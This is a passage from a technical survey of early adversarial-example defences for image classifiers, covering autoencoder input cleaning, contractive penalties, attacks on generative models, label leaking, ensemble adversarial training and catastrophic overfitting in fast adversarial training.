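Hein and colleagues repeated this comparison with more care on four datasets. They trained some networks to have low confidence on smoothed noise images. For others, they first altered each noise image, within a budget of 0.3, to make the current network as confident as possible. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the lowest possible confidence is 10%. Training on plain noise reduced the average confidence on new noise from 82.5% to 10%, but an attacker who altered the noise could still raise it to 98.5%. Training on altered noise kept confidence under attack to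 11.2%, even when the attack used five times as many steps as the one in training. Regenerating the hard cases during training made a large difference, as it had for adversarial examples.

In their MNIST experiment, plain noise was enough to keep the average confidence on altered noise to only 10.2%. The maxout network of 2014 had failed a similar test on the same digits. The two experiments used different noise, networks and training objectives, and nobody has shown which difference explains the disagreement.

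## The first experiments with autoencoders, smoothness penalties and generative models

Adversarial training prepares a network for one kind of attack. In 2013 and 2014 researchers also tried remedies based on what ordinary images look like. Ordinary images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, since random pixels almost never look like a digit. A model that has learned where real digits lie in that space might repair an altered image, ignore the alteration, or at least flag the image as unusual.

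### How autoencoders and generative models work

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $h$, called the code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image:

$$h = s(Wx+b), \qquad r(x) = s(W'h+b').$$

The function $s$ squashes each number into the range from 0 to 1. Training needs no labels and adjusts the weights $W$, $W'$ and the constants $b$, $b'$ to make the reconstruction $r(x)$ as close as possible to $x$. The network has to find regularities in the data if the code is shorter than the image, whereas with a code as long as the image it can copy the pixels and learn nothing.

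A denoising autoencoder learns to reconstruct an image from a damaged copy, so copying its input isn't enough. In *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008) set a random share of each image's pixels to zero and trained the network to output the original. They pictured the training images as lying near a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all images. Damage moves an image off this surface, and the network learns to move it back. They wanted to learn good features for classifiers, not to clean images, but an adversarial change looks like another kind of damage.

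Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, made this picture precise. If the damage is Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation $\sigma$, the best possible denoising autoencoder computes approximately

$$r^*(x) = x + \sigma^2\,\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x},$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability density of the data. The derivative points in the direction in which the density rises fastest, so the autoencoder moves every input towards more typical images.

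Suppose an image has two pixels that are usually about equally bright. We can model the data as a Gaussian centred on the line $x_1=x_2$, with a standard deviation of 0.3 along the line and 0.05 across it. In a direction where the data have variance $v$, the best denoiser keeps a fraction $v/(v+\sigma^2)$ of any deviation from the average image. With $\sigma=0.1$, it keeps 90% of a deviation along the line but only 20% of one across it, so it removes most of a change that makes an image atypical but little of a change that turns one typical image into another. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a perfectly trained network, while an attacker can look for inputs that a real autoencoder denoises badly.

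A contractive penalty pursues the same smoothness directly. Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, added this term to the reconstruction error:

$$\lambda\,\Big\|\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\Big\|_F^2 = \lambda\sum_{i,j}\Big(\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2.$$

Each derivative measures how fast one number in the code changes as one pixel gets brighter, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. By itself, the penalty would make the network give every image the same code, but the network is also trained to reconstruct its input. The total loss is therefore lowest when the code responds to the ways real images differ and ignores other changes. Alain and Bengio showed that training a denoising autoencoder with Gaussian noise of small variance $\sigma^2$ amounts to applying nearly the same penalty, with $\lambda=\sigma^2$,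 to the reconstruction instead of the code.

Generative models go further. An ordinary classifier is discriminative, which means that it learns only $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given the image. A generative model that learns the joint distribution of images and labels can classify by Bayes' rule:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}p(x,y')}.$$

There were two reasons to hope that a generative model would resist attack. It has to account for all the pixels, so it might not rely on the odd patterns that influence a discriminative classifier. It also provides $p(x)$, which should be low for an image unlike anything in the training data.

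### A classifier on autoencoder features

Szegedy and colleagues included an autoencoder among the MNIST models they attacked in 2013. It had one layer of 400 units and a sparsity constraint, which keeps most units near zero for any one image. They trained it until its features looked very good, then trained a softmax classifier on the units' activations without adjusting the features further.

The average minimum distortion for this classifier was 0.086, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two sigmoid networks trained on labels in the usual way. The attacker therefore had to make changes that were on average 48% and 32% larger, but still succeeded on every image. The autoencoder classifier also resisted transfer, misclassifying only 2.0% and 2.7% of the adversarial examples made for the two sigmoid networks, though their distortions were smaller than those usually needed to fool it. Examples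 made for a linear classifier had a larger average distortion, 0.14, and the autoencoder classifier misclassified 34.4% of them.

That linear classifier shows why a large minimum distortion can be misleading. It had no autoencoder, only extremely strong weight decay, and its minimum distortion of 0.14 was the largest of any model, but it misclassified 20% of ordinary test digits. The autoencoder classifier misclassified only 1.9%, close to the sigmoid networks' 1.64% and 1.54%. However, some of its advantage over those networks may come from its shape, because it had one hidden layer and they had two, and Szegedy and colleagues reported no network of the same shape trained on labels alone.

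A year later, Gu and Rigazio measured 0.098 for a classifier of the same design, compared with 0.084 and 0.087 for two ordinary networks. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, reached 0.095 without an autoencoder. The advantage of autoencoder features looks small on these figures.

Szegedy and colleagues also tested features learned without labels at a much larger scale. They trained a car detector on the top layer of the billion-parameter network that had learned from YouTube images, again keeping the features fixed. Small changes to the images made the detector miss cars it had recognised.

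### Cleaning the input

Gu and Rigazio first tried to get networks to classify MNIST adversarial examples correctly by using simple processing. They assumed that the regions where a network misclassifies images are small, so a random change would move an image out of them. They added Gaussian noise and averaged the predictions over 20 runs, and in a separate test they blurred the images.

A light blur with a five-pixel kernel reduced the error on adversarial examples from about 100% to between 43.5% and 68.3%, depending on the network, and raised the error on clean digits by 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. An 11-pixel kernel reduced the convolutional network's adversarial error slightly further but raised its clean error from 0.9% to 4.0%, and it made the other three networks worse on both clean and adversarial images. With added noise, the convolutional network correctly classified more than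 35% of its adversarial examples, with a similar increase in clean error. Gu and Rigazio concluded that the regions containing adversarial examples are fairly large, and that the adversarial changes consist mostly of fine detail, which blurring removes.

They then trained an autoencoder to turn adversarial examples back into the original digits. It had three hidden layers, of 256, 128 and 256 units. They also trained it to reproduce clean digits unchanged, since a defender doesn't know which images have been attacked. They used only examples from the training set to train it, and tested it on adversarial versions of new digits.

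Cleaning inputs with an autoencoder trained on a network's own adversarial examples cut that network's error on such examples from about 100% to less than 3%. An autoencoder trained on one network's adversarial examples also cleaned those made for the others, with an error of at most 9.2% for any pairing. The autoencoders barely reduced accuracy on clean examples.

All of this was a static test, because the attacker had made the examples for a classifier with no cleaner in front of it. Gu and Rigazio went on to attack the cleaner and the classifier together. If $r$ is the autoencoder and $f$ the classifier, the defended system is a single network, $f(r(x))$. Its gradient follows from the chain rule:

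$$\nabla_x L\big(f(r(x)),y\big)=\Big(\frac{\partial r}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_z L\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=r(x)}.$$

Backpropagation computes the gradient of the autoencoder and classifier combined as easily as that of the classifier alone, so the same attack works without modification. The attack found new adversarial examples that needed much smaller changes to the input than the old ones.

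| Network | Clean error, alone → with cleaner | Error on old adversarial examples, alone → with cleaner | Average distortion of new adversarial examples, alone → with cleaner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two layers of 100 units | 1.77% → 2.1% | 99.9% → 2.3% | 0.084 → 0.049 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 1.65% → 1.9% | 99.9% → 2.2% | 0.087 → 0.051 |
| Classifier on autoencoder features | 2.0% → 2.1% | 99.6% → 2.7% | 0.098 → 0.043 |
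| Convolutional network | 0.90% → 1.1% | 100% → 2.6% | 0.095 → 0.038 |

The convolutional network with its cleaner looks almost immune on the static test, but the adaptive attack fools it with changes 60% smaller than those needed without the cleaner. For the smallest network, the changes are 42% smaller.

The four-pixel classifier from earlier shows how both results can hold at once. Its score for the original image, $(0.6,\ 0.4,\ 0.5,\ 0.3)$, was 0.5, and FGSM flipped the answer by adding a change with the signs $(-,+,-,+)$. Put a cleaner in front that cancels any change in this pattern and, as an unintended side effect, stretches every other deviation from the original fivefold. With the cleaner in place, the score works out as

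$$s = 0.5 + 5(x_2-0.4) + 5(x_3-0.5).$$

The original image still scores 0.5, and so does the old adversarial example, because the cleaner restores it perfectly. But an attacker can now flip the answer by darkening the two middle pixels by slightly more than 0.05 each. The cleaner blocks changes in the direction it was built for but makes the system more vulnerable in another, reducing the L2 length of the smallest successful change from 0.118 to 0.071.

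Gu and Rigazio suggested that because their autoencoder learned to reconstruct digits without any information about the classifier, nothing in its training discouraged small errors that matter for the label. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by training the autoencoder and classifier together.

Their claim that the cleaner made the networks more vulnerable is also a little less certain than the table suggests, because a better attack might have fooled the undefended networks with smaller changes too. But the claim is probably right, since even the 0.058 that Szegedy and colleagues found for a network with the same layer sizes is above 0.049. Regardless of this comparison, the successful attacks show that the defended networks remained easy to fool.

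Gu and Rigazio found the same pattern with a standard denoising autoencoder, which they trained on digits with Gaussian noise and no adversarial examples. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, it reduced the error on old adversarial examples to between 4.9% and 11.5%. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the error was between 10.0% and 16.3%. The lighter noise may have worked better because it is about as large per pixel as the adversarial changes. They again reported that the combined network was easier to attack than the classifier alone, but gave no distortion figures.

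Later defences of the same kind, including MagNet and APE-GAN, cleaned inputs in more elaborate ways, but Carlini and Wagner showed in *MagNet and “Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks”* (2017) that they were ineffective on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Penalising sensitivity

Gu and Rigazio concluded that a defence has to be part of the classifier's own training. They proposed the Deep Contractive Network, which applies the contractive penalty to a classifier. Ideally, the penalty would measure how strongly the final output $y$ responds to the input:

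$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L\big(t^{(i)},y^{(i)}\big)+\lambda\,\Big\|\frac{\partial y^{(i)}}{\partial x^{(i)}}\Big\|_2\right).$$

The sum runs over the $m$ training images, and $t^{(i)}$ is the correct label of image $i$. They found this too expensive to compute during training, so they penalised each layer's response to the layer below:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L\big(t^{(i)},y^{(i)}\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{H+1}\lambda_j\,\Big\|\frac{\partial h_j^{(i)}}{\partial h_{j-1}^{(i)}}\Big\|_2\right).$$

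Here $h_0$ is the input, $h_1$ to $h_H$ are the hidden layers and $h_{H+1}$ is the output. By the chain rule, the derivative of the whole network is the product of the layers' derivatives, so if every layer responds weakly, the whole network does too. But the layer-wise penalty is stricter than necessary. If the first layer responds strongly to a pattern that the second layer filters out, the pattern can't affect the output, but the first layer's response still increases the penalty. Gu and Rigazio acknowledged that this limits what the network can learn.

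For the rectified units in their ordinary networks, the penalty is close to weight decay. Such a unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs, so its derivatives are zero when it is off and equal to its weights when it is on. The penalty therefore applies only to the weights of units that are on for a given image.

| Network | Clean error, ordinary → contractive | Average distortion, ordinary → contractive | Increase in distortion |
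|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two layers of 100 units | 1.8% → 2.3% | 0.084 → 0.107 | 27% |
| Two layers of 200 units | 1.6% → 2.0% | 0.087 → 0.102 | 17% |
| Classifier on autoencoder features | 2.0% → 2.0% | 0.098 → 0.106 | 8% |
| Convolutional network | 0.9% → 1.2% | 0.095 → 0.106 | 12% |

The attack still fooled every network on 100% of the images. Gu and Rigazio expected this because they believed that some change will always fool a classifier and that a defender can only make the smallest such change more noticeable. By that standard, the contractive networks improved only slightly, and the one that improved most made about 50 more errors per 10,000 clean digits.

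These percentages treat the distortion figures as RMS values. The printed formula has no square root, and if the figures were calculated that way, the L2 distance would grow by 13% in the best case instead of 27%. The autoencoder would also do less damage, reducing the distance for the smallest network by 24% instead of 42%. Neither result would change direction.

Training with plain Gaussian noise, a much older and simpler technique than the contractive penalty, gave most of the same benefit. For the network with two layers of 200 units, noise on the input raised the distortion from 0.087 to 0.095, and noise on every layer raised it to 0.099, with the same 2.0% clean error as the contractive version. The contractive penalty raised it to 0.102, and adding input noise to the penalty raised it to 0.108, with a clean error of 2.2%.

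Goodfellow and colleagues found training on noise almost useless, which seems to contradict this result, but they measured accuracy under a fixed perturbation limit that allows changes far larger than these minimum distortions. Neither Gu and Rigazio nor Goodfellow and colleagues tested the contractive networks at $\varepsilon=0.25$, so the networks' robust accuracy at that limit is unknown.

Another problem is that the penalty measures the slope at the training images, while robustness depends on the distance to the decision boundary. Multiplying all the weights and the constant of the four-pixel classifier by ten leaves the boundary where it was. But the probability of the correct class rises from 0.62 to 0.993, where the softmax curve is nearly flat, and the slope of that probability falls from 1.0 to 0.28. A penalty on the output's slope would therefore fall sharply, although robustness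 has not improved. Rifai and colleagues noted a similar effect in sigmoid units, which can reduce the penalty by moving to the flat ends of their range.

Flat outputs also make gradients less useful to an attacker, so some of the extra distortion in the contractive networks could come from the search missing smaller perturbations. The 100% success rate rules out strong gradient masking, but ruling out a weak form would have required a second, different kind of attack.

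### Attacking a generative model

Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether generative training protects a classifier. They attacked a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, which Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues had introduced the year before in *Multi-Prediction Deep Boltzmann Machines*.

A deep Boltzmann machine consists of layers of units, with the pixels $v$ at the bottom, hidden layers $h^{(1)}$ and $h^{(2)}$ above them and the label $y$ at the top. It assigns an energy to every combination of values. Leaving out the constant terms for single units, the energy is

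$$E(v,h,y)=-v^\top W^{(1)}h^{(1)}-h^{(1)\top}W^{(2)}h^{(2)}-h^{(2)\top}W^{(3)}y,$$

and the probability of a combination is

$$P(v,h,y)=\frac{e^{-E(v,h,y)}}{Z}.$$

Combinations with low energy are likely. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1, but computing it exactly takes far too long because it is a sum over every possible combination.

To classify an image, the program fixes the pixels and starts with rough guesses for everything else. It then updates each layer using the layers above and below it, and repeats this several times until the values settle. Multi-prediction training uses the same procedure. For each training example, it randomly hides about half of the pixels, and half the time the label too, and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the hidden values from the visible ones.

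Goodfellow, Courville and Bengio (2013) explain in *Joint Training of Deep Boltzmann Machines for Classification* that earlier deep Boltzmann machines classified poorly unless researchers trained them one layer at a time and then added a separate classifier. Their jointly trained version could classify well by itself, and an attacker could backpropagate through every step of its updates. This made it a good test case, because a successful attack would reveal a weakness in the generative model and not in an ordinary classifier added to it.

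The model had an error of 0.88% on clean digits and 97.5% on adversarial examples with $\varepsilon=0.25$. The ordinary maxout network had an error of 89.4% at the same $\varepsilon$. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to generative training, but that training clearly gave no protection here.

It isn't certain which version of the model Goodfellow and colleagues attacked. In the original paper on the model, the 0.88% error belongs to a version with an added discriminative classifier. A larger model without one had an error of 0.91%, a difference of three digits in 10,000. If they attacked the version with the classifier, the result doesn't isolate the generative part, although they said it did. But they may have quoted the wrong figure or trained a new model.

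The choice of model also limits the conclusion. Multi-prediction training teaches a model to fill in missing values, and its inventors said the resulting model was well suited to such tasks but not to producing realistic samples. A model that captured the distribution of digits more faithfully might have done better. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed for this in their discussion, concluding only that being generative is not sufficient, but in their closing summary they said more broadly that models of the input distribution are not resistant to adversarial examples.

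Two years later, the lecture *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (Goodfellow, 2016) gave a reason to expect the failure. Two generative models can agree almost perfectly on $p(x)$ and disagree completely about the labels. For an image far from any training data, one model might give a density of $10^{-9}$ as a 3 and $10^{-12}$ as a 7, and the other model the reverse. Both give the image the same negligible total density, and there are almost no training examples nearby, so training does little to favour either model. Yet by Bayes' rule, the first model gives a 99.9% probability to 3 and the second gives the same probability to 7. The argument is sound for points far from the data, but it doesn't show how often adversarial examples are such points.

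#### What the evidence covered on pretraining

The introduction to the 2014 paper lists pretraining, dropout and model averaging among the strategies that do not significantly reduce vulnerability. Pretraining here means first learning features without labels, then fine-tuning the whole network on labelled data. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an averaged ensemble of twelve networks and networks trained with dropout, but they describe no attack on a network they had pretrained and fine-tuned. They mention one such network, a fine-tuned Boltzmann machine with 0.79% error, only to compare its accuracy on clean digits.

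The claim about pretraining was therefore a reasonable inference from related cases, but in 2014 none of these papers had reported a direct test. Szegedy and colleagues had fooled classifiers built on features learned without labels, but they had deliberately skipped fine-tuning. The Boltzmann machine comes closer to a direct test if the attacked version had the added classifier, which starts from the generative model's weights and then trains on labels. Goodfellow's 2016 lecture again lists generative pretraining as a failed defence, along with cleaning by an autoencoder, but gives no measurements for either.

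### Low confidence as a warning

A defender might settle for a model that knows when it is out of its depth. The RBF network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested came closest to this. For each class it compares the input with a learned centre $\mu$, and its confidence has the form

$$p(y=1\mid x)=\exp\big(-(x-\mu)^\top B\,(x-\mu)\big),$$

where $B$ sets how quickly confidence falls with distance in each direction. The classes don't have to share a total of 100%, so the network can reject all ten digits at once.

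The RBF network's average confidence on the FGSM examples that fooled it was only 1.2%. This was possible because it didn't use a softmax, which over ten classes always gives its top choice at least 10%. On clean digits its average confidence was 60.6%, so a threshold between the two would have caught most of the mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks "naturally immune" because of this low confidence, although theirs still got more than half of the FGSM examples wrong. But FGSM only pushes an image away from its correct class. An attacker who knew about the threshold would also try to bring the image close to the centre of a wrong class, and Goodfellow and colleagues reported no such attack. The network is also a weak classifier, because its units don't recognise a digit that has shifted or changed shape much.

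Nguyen and colleagues proposed getting the same warning from a generative model. They attributed fooling images to the way a discriminative classifier divides the entire space of images between its classes. The region it assigns to "starfish" is far larger than the part that real starfish pictures occupy, so an image can lie deep inside that region and receive a confidence of 99.99% without resembling a starfish. A model of the joint distribution also supplies $p(x)$. If $p(x)$ is very low, the system can discount the label, however confident the classifier is.

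They couldn't test this, because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to images as large as ImageNet's. The Boltzmann machine experiment didn't test it either. Goodfellow and colleagues measured whether the model labelled adversarial digits correctly, but did not report whether it assigned them a low probability.

The argument is also stronger for fooling images than for adversarial examples, which start from a real picture and stay close to it. In the two-pixel example, moving the most typical image by 0.15 across the band of data reduces the density to about 1% of its former value, which an alarm could detect. Moving it the same distance along the band only reduces the density to 88%. An attacker who knows about the alarm can search for changes that keep the density high and also flip the label. Whether enough of these changes exist depends on the data and on how accurately the model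 has learned $p(x)$. Researchers could only begin to find out for photographs once much better generative models were available.

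## What happened when the defences were attacked again

Training on FGSM examples produced the largest measured gain of 2014, cutting a maxout network's error under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues measured that gain with the same one-step attack they had trained on. Researchers later used other attacks on networks trained this way, and then on many newer defences, and most of the gains disappeared. Usually the defence had blocked one kind of attack without removing the adversarial examples themselves.

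### Reading the label off the attack

Kurakin and colleagues scaled adversarial training up to ImageNet in 2016, training the image classifier Inception v3 on 50 machines. They replaced half of every batch of 32 images with adversarial copies and drew a new maximum perturbation size $\varepsilon$ at random for each copy, because a network trained at one fixed $\varepsilon$ became robust only at that value.

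The network trained with FGSM copies classified 76.6% of clean photographs correctly, but it got between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM examples right, at budgets of 2 to 16 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. This looked too good, because an attack should make images harder to classify. Kurakin and colleagues called the effect label leaking.

The leak comes from the $y$ in the FGSM formula. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the correct class, so the change to the image depends on that class. The weights of the four-pixel classifier have the signs $(+,-,+,-)$, so FGSM adds a change with the signs $(-,+,-,+)$ to every image of class A and the opposite change to every image of class B. The pattern alone therefore reveals the label. The linear classifier can't use this clue, since the pattern always moves its score towards the wrong class, but a deep network can learn to detect the pattern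 and infer the label from it.

Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made using the true label, but misclassifies one made from the same image without using it. The effect vanished when they used a one-step attack that moves the image towards the class the network considers least likely, which doesn't require the true label. A network trained and tested with that attack scored 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% to 73.4% under attack. Many-step attacks didn't cause label leaking either, presumably because their changes are less predictable.

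They also re-examined the adversarially trained MNIST classifier of 2014. It leaked at most 79 of the 10,000 test labels, at $\varepsilon=0.3$. Leaking therefore explains less than one percentage point of the 71-point improvement that Goodfellow and colleagues reported.

Many-step attacks did far more damage to the ImageNet result. The table shows accuracy for an ordinary network and for one trained on the least-likely-class attack.

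| Attack | Ordinary, ε = 2 | Trained, ε = 2 | Ordinary, ε = 16 | Trained, ε = 16 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8% | 73.5% | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 23.3% | 29.1% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Many steps away from the correct class | 31.4% | 30.0% | 25.9% | 23.2% |

Against attacks that took many small steps, the adversarially trained network was hardly better than the ordinary one, and in the last row it was slightly worse. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on many-step examples, but this didn't help, and they suspected that they needed much larger networks. Adversarial training slightly reduced accuracy on clean photographs, although in 2014 it had raised accuracy on MNIST. Training on random noise was useless, as it had been on MNIST.

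Their one consolation was that many-step examples seldom transferred between networks. At $\varepsilon=16$, the least-likely-class version fooled a second network 9% to 15% of the time, compared with 47% to 59% for FGSM. An attacker who couldn't see the trained network would have to rely on one-step examples, which the network seemed to resist.

### Two ways to lower the same loss

Tramèr and colleagues tested this conclusion a year later and found it wrong. They traced the problem to the training objective. A defender wants weights $\theta$ that minimise the worst loss within the budget:

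$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

One-step training replaces the inner maximum with the loss at a single point, the FGSM example:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,\,x_{\text{FGSM}},\,y)\big].$$

But $x_{\text{FGSM}}$ itself depends on $\theta$. A sufficiently flexible network can therefore make this loss small in two very different ways. It can be robust, so that

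$$L(\theta,x_{\text{FGSM}},y)\approx\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x',y)\approx 0,$$

or it can have gradients that lead FGSM to a harmless point:

$$L(\theta,x_{\text{FGSM}},y)\ll\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x',y).$$

Tramèr and colleagues call the second kind of solution degenerate. The training loss can't tell it apart from real robustness.

A classifier with one pixel shows how little it takes. Let $\delta$ be the change to the pixel, and let the answer be right whenever the score $s=0.5+8\delta$ is positive. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, FGSM darkens the pixel by 0.1, and the score falls to $-0.3$. Now add a small ripple:

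$$s=0.5+8\delta-0.2\sin(100\delta).$$

At $\delta=0$ the slope is now $8-20=-12$, so FGSM brightens the pixel, and the score rises to 1.41. The classifier looks robust, but darkening the pixel by 0.1 still gives a score of $-0.41$ and a wrong answer. An attack with two half-size steps also fails, because the first step moves to $+0.05$, where the slope is positive, and the second step moves back to 0. But an attacker who first moves the pixel by 0.05 in a random direction and then follows the gradient succeeds half the time.

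Tramèr and colleagues built their new attack on this idea. It changes the image randomly, using half the budget, and then applies a one-step attack with the other half. They tested this and other attacks on the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs at $\varepsilon=16$.

| Attack | Error of ordinary Inception v3 | Error after one-step training |
|---|---:|---:|
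| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, computed on a different network (Inception v4) | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random half-step, then one half-step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two half-steps along the gradient | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Adversarial examples made on another network are much weaker against the ordinary network than examples made on the ordinary network itself. Against the adversarially trained network they are stronger, so the defence protected less against black-box attackers than it had seemed to. The last two rows show a more serious weakness, because attacks on the trained network worked better when they started in a random direction than when they started along its own gradient.

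Other measurements support this. The one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a many-step attack could find on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's, 0.17 against 0.10, but they pointed in directions that were unhelpful to the attack. Tramèr and colleagues found similar effects in a second ImageNet architecture and in several MNIST networks, which makes it more likely that the 2014 network had a mild form of the problem.

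### Examples from other networks

The remedy was ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of its adversarial examples from the network being trained and the rest from other networks whose weights stay fixed. The network can't weaken the examples from the fixed networks by changing its own gradients, so it has to learn to classify them correctly.

Ensemble training improved on ordinary one-step training only against black-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues made adversarial examples on networks not used in the training and measured the error rate under the strongest of these attacks. For Inception ResNet v2, it was 44.4% without any defence, 34.5% after ordinary one-step training and 27.0% after ensemble training. The error rate on clean images rose from 19.6% to 20.2%. Against white-box attacks that used many steps or the random half-step, ensemble training did no better than ordinary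 one-step training.

The network ranked first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 defence competition, in which the attackers couldn't query the models. It scored 95.3% on deliberately easy images. The eventual winner, which cleaned images with a denoiser, also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against some of the submitted attacks. An average over attacks is a poor measure of security because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best.

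### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can also work for a while and then fail abruptly, which Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD drops to 0%, even on the training images, while accuracy under FGSM stays high.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded such a collapse on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=8/255$. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient at each image and the gradient at a random point nearby. Within a single pass it fell from 0.95 to 0.05, which means the two gradients went from pointing almost the same way to being almost at right angles. FGSM is exact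 only when the gradient is the same throughout the permitted region, so it was no longer a useful attack.

#### Does a random start help?

Wong and colleagues found a fast way to avoid the collapse. They started each attack from a random point within the budget, took one FGSM step and clipped the result. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training ended with 0% accuracy under PGD, while training with a random start and a step of 10/255 reached 46%. PGD training under a similarly accelerated schedule reached 51% but took more than five times as long. When the FGSM step was increased to 16/255, the collapse returned.

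They attributed the benefit to more varied training examples, since plain FGSM changes each pixel by exactly $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ and the network never trains on anything in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD examples after pushing every pixel change out to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, the same as with ordinary PGD examples, so this kind of variety isn't necessary.

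They proposed instead that the random start helps because it makes the changes smaller. For an image with $d$ pixel values and an FGSM step of size $\alpha$, they showed that the root-mean-square length of the change is

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}.$$

With $\alpha=1.25\varepsilon$, as Wong and colleagues recommended, the perturbation is 0.89 times the full FGSM length. It reaches the full length with $\alpha=2\varepsilon$, the step of 16/255 at which training collapsed. Plain FGSM with a smaller step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.4% under PGD, against 45.6% with the random start (both with early stopping). This is strong evidence that the random start helps by shortening the perturbation, though length may not be the only factor. The random half-step examples of Tramèr and colleagues are even shorter, at about 0.71 of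 the full length, yet an MNIST network trained on them had only 18% accuracy under PGD.

The random start also only postpones the trouble. In these experiments, plain FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6/255 and the random start extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was again 0%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore added a penalty that keeps the gradient consistent across the permitted region:

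$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is random noise within the budget. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but training took three times as long as with plain FGSM. The problem doesn't require a deep network either. In a network with one layer and four filters, a single filter that amplified fine noise was to blame, and setting it to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

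#### What the newest work adds

Later papers offer other explanations for the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links it to the network forgetting features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it with a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular answer. This second explanation is close to the one for label leaking, in which the attack's own pattern reveals the answer.

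Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed a collapse in much finer detail, saving the weights every few dozen batches. The collapse took about 75 batches. Over a slightly longer period, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also kept a running average of recent weights, which stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about 70% of the robustness. Training therefore puts almost no pressure on the collapsed weights to return to the average, which fits the idea that the objective does not separate the two kinds of solution.

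Pan's fix is to reset the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops more than 8 points below its best. He combined this with penalties on the difference between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, and none of four with them. The method reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack with roughly half the computation of PGD training with averaged weights, which reached 50.49%. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%. The resets also don't prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually drift too.

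Pan reprints results from a 2026 benchmark that compared 21 training methods, 19 of them fast, under one protocol. The results show how fragile such fixes can be. NuAT reached 50.1% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 but only 14.4% on the harder CIFAR-100, where PGD training reached 21.4%. ELLE, a method designed to prevent the collapse, averaged 32% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points between runs. Plain FGSM training scored 37.3%, because the benchmark kept the weights that had done best under PGD and discarded the collapsed ones.

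This last figure is the strongest evidence for the 2014 idea. One-step training produces some real robustness if it stops in time, but knowing when to stop requires testing the network with a stronger attack than FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues used the error on adversarial validation images to decide how long to train. If FGSM produced those images, as seems likely, their rule would have favoured a collapsed network over one that hadn't collapsed. Their network probably hadn't collapsed completely, because it misclassified 17.9% of FGSM examples but under 1% of clean digits, and collapsed networks do about equally well on both.

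Wong and colleagues also showed that one-step training can produce a robust network on digits. They trained a small MNIST network with a random start and checked it with an exact solver. For 96.8% of test images, the solver proved that no change within $\varepsilon=0.1$ could fool the network, compared with 96.7% for PGD training. The proof doesn't extend to $\varepsilon=0.3$, where the calculation was too large, or to the networks of 2014, which were trained without a random start.

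### Defensive distillation

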